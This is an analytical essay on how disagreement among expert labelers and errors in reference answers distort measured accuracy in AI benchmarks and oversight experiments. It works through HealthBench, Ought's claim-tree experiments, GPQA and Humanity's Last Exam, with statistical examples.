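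*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) states that "Physician disagreement sets a structural ceiling on performance". In HealthBench, physicians decide whether an AI's reply to a health question meets a given criterion, and they were split on 22.5% of cases. But 77% of their individual verdicts were "met". A program that answered "met" every time, without reading the replies, would therefore match a physician 77% of the time, about as often as physicians matched one another.

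Macro-F1 gives the two verdicts equal weight, so a grader can't score well just by favoring the more common one. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) confirmed on 3,000 HealthBench examples that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians more closely than physicians agreed with each other (macro-F1 of 0.707 versus 0.681).

Comparisons of this kind are fair only if the system and the human are scored against the same kind of label. Suppose three experts err independently and any two of them agree on 80% of questions. A system only as accurate as one expert would match their majority vote about 86% of the time, because the majority is right more often than any one expert. Comparing that 86% with the 80% agreement between experts would make the system look six points better than a human, even though the two are equally accurate.

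*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) looked for this problem in studies of AI models that grade software work, such as code summaries. It held a human's ratings out of the pool and compared each model with that human. In this comparison, the models that the original studies had ranked best scored below the human baseline overall.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. Its AI grader matched the majority of three physicians with 94.5% accuracy. The physicians averaged 92.3% when each was scored against the other two, with a fourth breaking ties. The grader and the physicians were still scored against slightly different reference labels, so the grader's two-point lead may not mean much.

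### Working out expert accuracy from agreement

If agreement isn't the ceiling, it may still help to estimate it. Let *p* be expert accuracy, the share of questions that a single expert answers correctly. Two equally good experts who err independently are both right on *p*² of the questions and both wrong on (1 − *p*)². On yes-or-no questions they agree in both cases, so the agreement rate is

*A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

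Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (1 ± √(2*A* − 1)) / 2

With *A* = 0.80, the square root is 0.775, and *p* is either 0.887 or 0.113. If *p* is 0.887, the ceiling against a single expert is near 89%, and an experimenter who assumed the ceiling was 80% would stop looking for improvements too early.

The other solution, 0.113, describes two experts who are usually wrong and therefore usually agree. Their agreement rate alone can't distinguish them from two good experts. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) shows that the ambiguity remains with three independent jurors, even when every pattern of votes is used, and that assuming each juror is right more than half the time resolves it. That assumption is normally safe for specialists working in their own field, but less safe if the experimenter chose the questions because the obvious answer is wrong.

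The assumption that the experts are equally good also matters. An expert who is right 95% of the time and one who is right 83% of the time also agree on about 80% of questions, as do a perfect expert and one who is right 80% of the time. When the experts differ in accuracy, the ceiling depends on whose answers the experimenter uses as labels. For independent experts with some skill, the ceiling equals the agreement rate only if one expert is perfect and the labels come from the other.

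A third independent expert removes the need for this assumption. For any pair, 2*A* − 1 equals (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1), so three agreement rates give three equations for three accuracies. For example, if experts 1 and 2 agree on 80% of questions, 1 and 3 on 74%, and 2 and 3 on 70%, their accuracies are about 92%, 85% and 78%.

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) use a similar product structure in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* to estimate the accuracies of many classifiers at once. Uebersax (1989) had already described models for inferring the accuracy of yes-or-no ratings from agreement in *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement*, and cautioned that for some kinds of rating the models yield only an upper bound.

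A ceiling inferred from expert agreement can be too low. This happened in research on electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of electrical activity in the brain. By 2020, the best program for sorting EEG recordings into normal and abnormal was 89.8% accurate on a standard dataset. One group suggested a ceiling near 90%, by analogy with how often experts agree in routine practice. Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues (2024) then reached 99.0% in *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification*.

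The independence formula gives an estimate closer to 99% than the raw agreement rate does, but still too low. Agreement of 90% implies that each expert is about 95% accurate. Perhaps the dataset's labels are better than routine readings, or the program has learned some of the labellers' mistakes. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless assume that expert agreement sets a ceiling on accuracy for a broader dataset, on which they reached 86.7%.

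### When experts make the same mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption for experts who trained on the same textbooks. Let *r* be the correlation between two experts' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions. A positive correlation adds *rp*(1 − *p*) to the share of questions that both get right and the same amount to the share that both get wrong. The agreement rate becomes

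*A* = 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

The same 80% agreement is then compatible with very different levels of accuracy. The table uses the solution for *p* that is at least one half.

| Error correlation (*r*) | Expert accuracy (*p*), and ceiling against one expert | Both experts wrong | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 1% of questions | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 7% | 9% |
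| 0.5 | 0.72 | 18% | 22% |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 40% | 50% |

If the correlation between the experts' errors is 0.5, the ceiling on measurable accuracy is lower than the agreement rate. If the correlation is 0.6, the experts are no more accurate than chance, even though they still agree on four questions in five.

Suppose two experts answer 100 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 20. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those 20, so they average ten errors each, plus one more for each question that both get wrong. Their average accuracy therefore can't be higher than 90%, however correlated their errors are. It could be far lower, because the agreement rate doesn't limit how many of the 80 agreed answers are wrong. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, base a test for superhuman accuracy on an upper bound of this kind.

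Experts' errors can be correlated even if they share no misconception. Suppose two experts always get the easier half of the questions right and err independently on the harder half. If they agree on 80% of all questions, they agree on 60% of the harder half, which implies an accuracy of 72% on that half and 86% overall. The correlation between their errors across all questions is then 0.16, because both find the same questions hard.

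Measuring *r* requires known answers, and there are good measurements for AI models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between the errors of two AI judges was 0.39, and pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Some of those items may have wrong labels, which would make nine correct judges look wrong together and inflate the correlation. Even so, the values of 0.3 and 0.5 in the table look realistic for models, and there is no obvious reason to assume that human experts trained in the same field are much more independent.

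Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of AI models judge the same claims. In one comparison, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another comparison, that share rose slightly. How often two judges are wrong together also depends on how often each is wrong, so recruiting experts from varied backgrounds helps little if the added experts are less accurate.

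Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without known answers. They asked both models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But the check misses errors where a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors.

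Adding more experts doesn't remove the problem. A mistake that all three experts share raises the agreement of every pair, so the three-expert calculation gives a higher estimate of accuracy. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise concludes that an error common to a whole panel of AI judges can't be detected from their scores and disagreements without an outside reference or further assumptions.

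### Practitioners who agreed and were at chance

The company with two versions of a checkout page could ask a few experienced people to pick one and use their pick as the label. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tested how good such picks are. Fifteen practitioners, each with at least two years' experience running A/B tests, saw screenshots of two versions of a web page and predicted which had won. In an A/B test, a company shows each version to some of its customers and compares the results, so the right answer didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

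The study used 50 past tests, half won by the existing page and half by the new version. New versions had won 76% of the decisive tests in the catalogue that supplied the data, so without this balance, anyone who always picked the new version would have looked skilled. All 50 results were statistically significant, which was true of fewer than half of the catalogue's declared winners. Dooskin excluded practitioners who had studied the catalogue and dropped any answer about a test the respondent recognised, which left 740 answers.

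The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, and only 49.3% of the time when they were highly confident. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests. Yet they agreed with one another fairly well, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.53.

If the experts chose the two versions about equally often, that kappa corresponds to agreement on roughly 76% of the tests. If their errors were independent, this would imply an expert accuracy of about 86%, but a scheme that predicted every test correctly would have scored 48% against the majority's labels.

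Dooskin explains the majority's failure by saying that pooling experts "moves nothing, because they share the error". A simpler explanation is that the practitioners had no skill to pool. A majority vote among fifteen people guessing independently is no more accurate than one person guessing, and would get about 25 of 50 right. With an individual accuracy of 48.5%, the majority would be expected to get about 23 right. A result of 24 is therefore unsurprising with or without shared errors.

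Independent guessing does not explain the kappa of 0.53, because it would produce a kappa near zero. The practitioners had similar ideas about which pages win. But on these tests those ideas were right about as often as they were wrong, so the practitioners agreed on wrong answers about as often as on correct ones.

Shared errors would matter more if the practitioners had a little skill, and the study is too small to rule that out. The 95% interval for their kappa with the real outcomes runs from −0.24 to 0.17, which on balanced tests means an accuracy between 38% and about 58%. If 15 practitioners were each 58% accurate and made independent errors, their majority vote would get around 37 of the 50 right. A score of 24 would then be strong evidence that shared errors had kept pooling the votes from improving accuracy. So Dooskin's explanation could be correct, but the results can also be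 explained without it.

The majority's own score is also imprecise. The majority got 24 of 50 right, which is compatible with a long-run accuracy from about 35% to 61%. The 740 answers help less than they seem to, because they concern the same 50 tests and the practitioners often gave the same answers. Dooskin estimates that the 15 practitioners' answers carried as much information as those of 1.8 independent experts.

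Dooskin's company sells predictions of this kind, so poor human results make its product look better, and the paper discloses this conflict of interest. The company has released the practitioners' answers but keeps the answer key private, so outsiders can check the practitioners' agreement more easily than their accuracy.

An earlier contest that Dooskin cites had a similar result. More than 200 practitioners predicted the outcomes of eight real tests. They averaged 2.3 correct, and nobody got the six needed for a prize. Dooskin describes that average as chance. Guessing between two answers would average four correct, so the contest presumably allowed a third answer, such as "no difference".

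Screenshots may contain too little information for anyone to predict a winner, and most questions that experts judge are probably easier to answer. But nobody could have told from the practitioners' agreement that these questions were so hard. The AI models in the study behaved similarly. Two of them had a kappa of 0.74 with each other but only about 0.2 with the real outcomes, and Dooskin suggests that models and practitioners have absorbed the same folk wisdom about web design. If so, a decomposition scheme built from such models could score well against a panel of practitioners but be of little use to the company choosing a checkout page.

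## Expert labels in published decomposition experiments

Ought's 2020 experiment on arguments about film reviews is worth examining closely because Ought reviewed the scheme's errors and listed those it blamed on the expert's claim. The experiment is small and old, and it used no language model.

### Ought's experiment on film reviews

Each trial began with a film review by Roger Ebert. An expert read the whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false, and that opinion became the reference label. The same expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, and a second expert chose quotations from the review to rebut it.

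Ought called the result a claim tree. At depth 0, the tree is just the claim. At depth 1, it adds quotations for and against the claim. At depth 2, the claim rests on several subclaims, each with its own quotations.

The judges never saw the review, and each judgment covered a single step. One judge might read a subclaim with its quotations and estimate how likely it was to be true. Another might read the main claim and estimate how likely it was if all its subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step. The scheme accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed.

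A claim passed if a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates exceeded a threshold. A low percentile lets the most sceptical judges veto a claim. Ought chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true.

The analysis covers 2,722 judgments on 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones.

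| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims rejected | 26 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 24 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

(The first two columns add up to 51, apparently because they include two trees that had too few judgments for the main analysis.)

Rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51, so judges who saw only the claim could barely tell true claims from false ones. At depth 2 they caught nearly all the false claims but also rejected more than half of the true ones. Ought says the results don't show whether depths 1 and 2 really differ. With 49 trees, the 95% interval around 0.69 is about 0.55 to 0.80, and it isn't adjusted for the settings having been chosen afterwards.

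### Disagreement among judges and doubt about the label

The judges often disagreed widely about the same step, which made the method brittle. At depth 2, accuracy was 0.67 with the 1st percentile and a 29% threshold, 0.59 with the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold, and 0.55 with the median and a 75% threshold.

The weakest-step rule makes this worse. Depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average. If judges passed each sound step 90% of the time, independently of the others, a completely sound tree of that size would pass only about 64% of the time.

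All of this is error in the scheme, so it lowers true accuracy, *a*. More judges or clearer instructions might reduce it without changing the labels. For example, one false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats". The review showed elsewhere that they were older, but no short quotation made this clear. The label looks sound, and the weakness looks like the scheme's, because it showed judges so little.

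The judges' disagreement can't be used to estimate label accuracy, *q*. Each claim was labeled only by the person who wrote it, so there isn't even an agreement rate between experts to work from. If the experts were right as often as they thought, the 90% rule would still allow about five wrong labels among 49.

Ought's review of errors suggests that the problem may have been bigger. It used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, which gave 12 false negatives (true claims rejected) and 9 false positives (false claims accepted). That leaves 28 of 49 trees scored as correct, or 57%. (The 0.59 reported for the same settings would be 29 trees.) Ought judged the truth of the main claim ambiguous for 5 of the 12 false negatives, and judged the claim "not necessarily false" for 3 of the 9 false positives.

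Those eight trees could move the score a long way:

| Treatment of the eight doubtful trees | Scored as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the labels | 28 of 49 | 57% |
| Drop the trees | 28 of 41 | 68% |
| Reverse the labels | 36 of 49 | 73% |

Dropping them seems fairer than reversing them, since a claim can be "not necessarily false" without being true. Dropping them still raises the score by 11 points, nearly as much as the 14-point difference between depth 0 and depth 2 in the main results.

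But 68% is not a corrected score, because Ought looked for doubtful claims only among the errors, and dropping errors can only raise the score. Some of the 28 trees scored as correct may also have had doubtful claims, in which case the scheme was marked correct for matching labels it could equally well have missed. The eight doubtful trees are 38% of the 21 errors. If doubt were equally common among the correct trees, about 11 of them would be doubtful too. Dropping all 19 would leave 17 correct out of 30, which is 57% again.

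Ought listed the doubtful claim as the only cause for just two of the eight trees, and in all three false positives the judges had also overlooked missing evidence. The eight trees cannot simply be subtracted from the errors behind the 0.69, because those errors (14 false negatives and one false positive) came from different settings.

The review shows that an expert can be 90% sure of a claim that colleagues later find ambiguous. Ought proposed having several people check each claim before anyone built a tree on it, which would also have produced some data on agreement.

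Owain_Evans (2020) shared the results of Ought's experiments in a forum post, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai commented that the experiments "do not seem very conclusive" and asked whether this was the last update on them.

### Reference answers about research papers

Ought later tested decomposition with language models doing the steps. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) started with a simple program for answering questions about research papers, looked for the step where it failed, improved that step and repeated the process. They compared the resulting program with a baseline that picked the most relevant paragraph and answered from it.

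| Task | Test items | Baseline | Final decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

For the tasks about trials, two paid workers separately wrote what they believed was the right answer. A trusted Ought worker then reviewed both drafts and wrote the final version. The reviewer could sometimes accept a draft, but more often the drafts needed substantial changes. The final answers may be fine if the drafts were just careless, but if the questions were hard, another reviewer might have made different changes. The acknowledgements credit one person with most of the reference answers, so any blind spot that person had could affect many labels.

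Reppert and colleagues report "strong agreement among human raters" for the two placebo questions but give no figure. They give no agreement result for adherence (how well participants stuck to the treatment), which they describe as more subjective.

Two published examples show how subjective expert labels could be. In one, the program answered that 149 children entered the study and that each was followed up for two years, which counted as an error because the reference answer was "Not mentioned". In the other, the reference answer was that adherence was "probably 100%", because the study lasted two hours and began straight after participants were assigned to groups. Adherence was inferred from the study's design in the second case, while a statement about follow-up received no credit in the first. A different expert might easily have labelled either one the other way.

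The papers contained information about adherence for only 56 of the 135 groups of participants. A program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored about 59%, which is better than the baseline. The decomposition's lead over that program is 11 points, compared with 17 over the baseline, and a few dozen debatable labels could affect a lead of that size.

Reppert and colleagues also corrected reference answers whenever they noticed mistakes during the evaluation. This was reasonable, but people are most likely to notice a wrong label when a program's answer contradicts it. The corrections therefore probably raised scores, much as reviewing only the program's apparent errors would.

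None of this casts much doubt on the largest gains, because independent label errors wouldn't produce a rise from 25% to 65%. A bigger worry for those gains is that the test set had only 20 items.

The fourth task used questions from QASPER, a dataset whose creators did check their labels. In *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*, Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021) had language-processing practitioners write questions after seeing only a paper's title and abstract, and had other practitioners answer them from the full text. They checked 100 questions with several answers each and found that 75.8% of the individual answers were correct and 98% of the questions had at least one correct answer.

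Reppert and colleagues counted an answer as right if it meant the same as the expert answers. If they compared it with one expert's answer, the ceiling would be about 76%, and a score of 69% would be close to the best possible. If matching any of several experts was enough, the ceiling would be nearer 98%, and the same score would leave almost a third of the task unsolved. Under that rule, a program could also get credit for matching a wrong answer.

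### Human judgments as the target

An experimenter can avoid the question of whether a label is true by making the human judgment itself the target. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) did this in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, a project related to decomposition that didn't test a decomposition scheme. They wanted programs to predict what a person would conclude after careful thought, using mostly quick judgments as training data. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* compares this with training a fast system to imitate the results of a slower process, a step in some plans for scaling up human oversight.

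Volunteers gave probabilities for comparisons that called for rough estimation, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and for claims by politicians and journalists, which the volunteers could research online. They gave a first answer within 15 or 30 seconds and could then revise it twice, with up to six more minutes for the last revision of a political claim. A program's score was the average squared difference between its prediction and the volunteer's final probability.

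Evans and colleagues included a program that had the true answers and predicted that everyone would give them with complete confidence. On the political claims its error was 0.242, while a program that always predicted 50% had an error of 0.137. On the estimation questions the errors were 0.216 and 0.138. The program with the true answers scored worse because people are seldom certain. If a volunteer gives a true claim a probability of 70%, a prediction of 100% has a squared error of 0.09, while a prediction of 50% has a squared error of 0.04.

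That result makes sense for predicting what people will say, but it would be absurd as a measure of who is right about politics. No label can be wrong when the target is the volunteer's own judgment.

The judgments could still be unreliable because the same person might answer differently on another day. Evans and colleagues report that they could hardly tell real differences between volunteers from noise, and couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally skilled. They don't estimate how consistently one person would answer the same question, so it's unclear how small a program's error could get. They acknowledge that the dataset has "serious limitations", including that slow judgments were only a little better than fast ones.

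For the political claims, the researchers treated professional fact-checkers' verdicts as the truth. In a footnote, they describe such a verdict as "just an especially slow judgment" by an expert, which is a fair description of most reference labels. They give no figure for how often fact-checkers agree.

### Keeping the questions on which experts are sure

Measuring label accuracy is expensive, so experimenters often try to choose questions whose labels are likely to be right. Examples include Ought's 90% rule and the filtered subsets of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

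Choosing questions this way usually raises the ceiling on measurable accuracy, provided that confident experts are right more often. But it also removes hard questions, which are the ones oversight is meant to help with. Ought's claims stayed close to the text of the review, and Ought warns that the results may provide little evidence about claims that need more complex inferences.

The loss can reverse a comparison between two schemes. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Experts are sure about 600, where 98% of the labels are right, and unsure about 400, where 75% are right. Scheme A answers 95% of the first group and 60% of the second correctly, while Scheme B answers 94% and 80% correctly. Within each group, the schemes' errors are independent of the label errors.

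| | True accuracy, all questions | Measured accuracy, all questions | Measured accuracy, "sure" questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme A | 81.0% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| Scheme B | 88.4% | 81.3% | 92.2% |

Filtering raises the accuracy ceiling from 89% to 98%, but it also makes the worse scheme score higher than the better one. The full set ranks the schemes correctly despite its much noisier labels. The filtered comparison would be the better one if the schemes were only going to face questions like the first 600.

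### Keeping the questions on which strong models disagree

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, selected questions in almost the opposite way. They had two strong models answer multiple-choice questions from three difficult benchmarks, GPQA, SuperGPQA and HLE, and kept the 620 on which exactly one model matched the reference answer. This makes sense for a test of how to settle disagreements, since the models don't disagree on questions they both get right.

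They then compared two procedures. In a debate, each model defends its original answer for five rounds and a weaker model picks the winner. In disagreement resolution, the models look for the premise or step they disagree about, and either can adopt the other's answer. Like decomposition, this reduces a large question to a smaller one. The weaker model's final answer matched the reference 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution and 49.2% after debate.

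Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a well-defined true answer is harder to guarantee when disagreements occur naturally. They don't estimate how many of the 620 labels are wrong. A fair number may be, at least among the 168 questions from HLE. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, could confirm only 668 of that benchmark's 2,500 questions as originally released. They revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Not every revision changed an answer, so the share of wrong labels is lower than the combined share of questions revised or left unresolved. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports an audit by the company FutureHouse, and notes that the experts who originally reviewed the questions spent only a few minutes on each. The exact share of wrong answers in HLE is disputed.

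Selecting for disagreement could make the problem worse, because questions that divide strong models are often the ones that experts find hard too. How much worse depends on some assumptions. Take 1,000 yes-or-no questions, of which 800 are easy and 200 hard, and suppose that the two models and the label all err independently within each group:

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
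| Each model is right on | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| Labels that are wrong | 16 (2%) | 40 (20%) | 56 (5.6%) |
| Questions on which the models disagree | 76 | 96 | 172 |
| Wrong labels among those | 1.5 | 19 | 21 (12%) |

The filter raises the share of wrong labels from 5.6% to 12% because hard questions produce both more disagreement and more label errors. If all 1,000 questions were equally hard, the share wouldn't change.

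With more answer options, the filter also removes some wrong labels. If the label is wrong and both models give the correct answer, neither matches the label and the filter removes the question. This probably happens quite often, since Zhai and colleagues found that models' accuracy on faulty HLE questions rose by 30 to 40 points after correction. In the example, if there are four options and wrong answers are spread evenly over the three incorrect ones, only about 6% of the retained labels are wrong, hardly more than before. If the models and the experts tend to choose the same wrong option, the share rises back towards 12%. These percentages are based on invented inputs, and the true share among the 620 questions could be lower or higher.

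There is better evidence that wrong labels are more common where a good model contradicts the label. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) re-examined exam questions that at most one of the tested models had answered correctly, and found two wrong answer keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school statistics exam. *AtomCite* (2026) describes programs that check whether a cited page supports a claim. Two people who could not see the labels reviewed cases labelled as errors. The labels were wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the study's own program had disputed them, compared with 2.3% of those where only other programs had.

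So it matters which model disputes the label. On 218 of the 620 questions in the data from Jiang and colleagues, only the lower-scoring model of the pair matched the reference answer. An audit should probably start with these questions, because their labels are more suspect. The researchers also checked their results by removing questions until each model matched about half of the labels, and disagreement resolution still did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. But this check raises the share of the more suspect questions from 35% to about 50%, so it can't resolve doubts about the labels.

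If wrong labels were independent of the procedures' errors, they would make the measured lead smaller than the true one. With 12% wrong labels, the yes-or-no formula gives a true lead of about 17 points, compared with the measured 12.9. Errors shared by the labels and the procedure are more troubling. The weaker model almost always accepted whatever answer the two strong models agreed on, so if their discussion led both to the same misconception that the question's author held, the procedure's wrong answer would be scored as correct.

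On the HLE questions, one pair of models scored 38% to 39% after disagreement resolution. Picking one of the two original answers at random would have scored 50%, so discussion moved this pair away from the reference answers more often than towards them. The models may have argued themselves out of correct answers, or some of the reference answers may have been wrong. The other pair scored 59% to 63% on its own selection of HLE questions, so bad labels are probably not the whole explanation. Checking the 88 questions that the first pair answered would help distinguish between these explanations, as long as the checkers also looked at questions where the final answer matched the reference.

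## How often experts disagree and why

Experts often disagree even about things they judge every day. Borgohain and Mariathas collect examples from medicine. Pathologists reading breast biopsies had a concordance of 75.3%, which fell to 48% for borderline cases. Radiologists disagree about 30–40% of the time. When psychiatrists diagnosed major depression using structured criteria, their kappa was only 0.28.

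How an experimenter should handle disagreement depends on its cause. A second look may settle a disagreement between two radiologists if one of them was careless, but it won't help if the scan is blurred.

### Five causes of disagreement

Experts sometimes misread a table or make a calculation mistake on a question they could have answered correctly. Such errors probably help explain why specialists in the study by Huang and colleagues got only 60.8% of the known-answer items right. Answer keys contain errors too. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran 12 AI models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exams. The 63 wrong keys affect just over 1% of those questions, and there may be other wrong keys that the models didn't dispute.

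Experts also disagree because they lack information. Two physicians grading advice about a headache may not know the patient's age, so one imagines a student and the other a pensioner. In other cases, the question is complete, but only one of the experts has read the paper that answers it.

When a claim or question is ambiguous, experts who agree on the facts can give different answers because they interpret the wording differently. For example, if a drug reduces the average hospital stay but not the typical patient's, two specialists can read the trial correctly and still disagree on whether the drug "shortens hospital stays." One question in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the expert-written benchmark discussed earlier, asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, of which laboratories have made only a handful of atoms. Critics replied that oganesson may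 be neither noble nor a gas, and that published lists of the Earth's noble gases omit it.

Experts can also disagree because the evidence doesn't settle the question. For example, two economists with the same data may disagree about how much a rate cut will raise inflation. There may well be a true answer, but a panel of experts can't yet determine it.

Finally, experts may apply different standards or values. One designer may prefer the checkout page that sells more this month, while another prefers the one that leads to fewer refunds. HealthBench lists risk tolerance and preferred communication style among the reasons its physicians disagreed. Such questions may have no single right answer, in which case they need a different kind of scoring.

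| Cause | Would more time remove it? | Would better wording? | Would more experts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error | Often | Rarely | Yes, unless they make the same mistake |
| Missing information | Yes, if the expert can look it up | Yes, if the question can supply it | Only if one of them knows and can tell the others |
| Ambiguous wording | No | Yes | No, though a split may reveal the problem |
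| Divided field | Only if new research settles it | No | No, but they would show how divided it is |
| Different standards or values | Rarely | Often, by stating which standard to apply | No |

Researchers can't tell from two experts' answers alone why they disagree. They need more information, such as the experts' explanations or a second round of answers.

### How GPQA's experts checked each other

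In 2023, researchers from NYU, Cohere and Anthropic built GPQA, a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, for research on oversight. They wanted questions that specialists could answer and other capable people could not, so that experimenters could test whether non-experts reach the right answer with help from an AI. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, skilled non-experts scored only 34% even with web access. Guessing would score 25% on average.

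In a post on an NYU website, lead author David Rein explained how the team checked the questions. Two other experts in the same field tried to answer each question, and the writer could revise it once, after the first attempt. The experts chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. The team read all their comments and found that in 25% of the disagreements, the expert had admitted or described making a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%.

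By Rein's estimate, up to 35% of the questions could therefore be faulty, or up to 26% after allowing for the mistakes validators admitted. These are upper bounds because a validator can also get a good question wrong. That must have happened fairly often, since the questions were very hard and an expert spent roughly 15 minutes on each. Some validators presumably made mistakes they never recognised, so the true share of faulty questions could be well below 26%.

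This bound could be too low, though, because it assumes that validators never choose the writer's answer to a faulty question. With four options, they would do so a quarter of the time just by guessing. If they did, and made no other unrecognised mistakes, 26% disagreement would imply that about 35% of the questions were faulty. That is an extreme case, because experts do make mistakes on hard questions.

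The full collection has 546 questions, according to the blog post *What the hell Is GPQA, anyway?*, and two smaller versions contain 448 (the main set) and 198 (the "diamond" set). A question entered the diamond set only if both validators answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. The 65% figure is for the full collection, though Artificial Analysis attributes it to the diamond set. Expert accuracy on the diamond set was 81.3%, according to the benchmark catalogue LabIndex.

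Rein estimates that between 74% and 100% of the diamond questions are sound, and guesses that the share is near the top of that range. The share depends on how often validators chose the writer's answer for the wrong reasons. Suppose 20% of the original questions were faulty, and only those on which both validators matched the writer were kept. If validators matched the writer on a quarter of the faulty questions, independently of each other, only about 3% of the remaining questions would be faulty. If a common misconception led them to match on half, about 12% would be. Requiring two experts to match the writer therefore filters out unrelated slips well, but is much less effective against mistakes that all three share.

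### What a benchmark with errors can still measure

Rein wrote the post after people on Twitter found a mistake in one GPQA question and took it as a reason to distrust the whole benchmark. He replied that the benchmark probably contained many more mistakes but was useful anyway.

Suppose 26% of the questions are faulty and models learn to answer the sound ones first. A model that improves from 40% to 60% has probably become better at science. Above 74%, gains would come increasingly from predicting the writers' mistakes, so experimenters should be wary of comparing models beyond that point, but the errors don't invalidate lower scores. Rein thinks it matters more whether the questions test the right skills, and that some ways of making questions achieve high agreement between experts by testing something less relevant.

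This seems broadly right, but 74% is a cautious cutoff. Because it is an agreement rate, a model could keep improving at science well past it if most of the remaining disagreements were the validators' own mistakes. The argument also assumes that models learn the sound questions first. A model that happens to share the writers' misconceptions could gain on other models at any score.

A faulty question can still have a correct answer. The physics question that started the argument referred to the "Kraus operators" of a quantum state, although only processes that change states have such operators. It also contained a wrong coefficient. A validator who admitted a careless mistake on the question still accepted the official answer afterwards, noting that a solver could have reached it by elimination. Another physicist told Rein that the answer was correct. Rewording the question would improve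 it without changing any model's score much.

Models now score close to the maximum on the diamond set. In September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* listed a best score of 95.45%, equivalent to 189 of the 198 questions. The next two models scored 95.20% and 94.70%. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the set, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calls GPQA "clearly saturated".

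These scores are some evidence that the labels are good. If models and question writers made errors independently, a model would be unlikely to score 95% unless about 95% of the labels were right. But LabIndex reports Epoch AI's estimate that about 8% of the diamond questions, or about 16, may be invalid. If so, a model that misses only nine questions must match the official answer on at least seven of the invalid ones. Those answers may be right despite bad wording, as with the Kraus operators, or the estimate may be slightly too high. The model may also have learned the writers' mistakes or seen the questions in training.

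### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors designed HLE to be harder than GPQA. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how they selected the questions. A contributor first tried each question on several leading models. All of the models had to fail a short-answer question, and all but one had to fail a multiple-choice question. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers. The final set has 2,500 questions.

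A question with a wrong official answer can pass this test because a model that answers it correctly appears to fail. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers and all of those got through, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers. HLE's makers didn't expect reviewers to verify each solution in full, and the $500,000 prize pool and chance of co-authorship gave contributors a reason to submit questions that models couldn't answer.

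In 2025, FutureHouse audited 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, using outside experts and its own AI agent for searching the literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points, conflicted with published evidence. The literature supported about half of the answers, and about a fifth were "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on interpretation.

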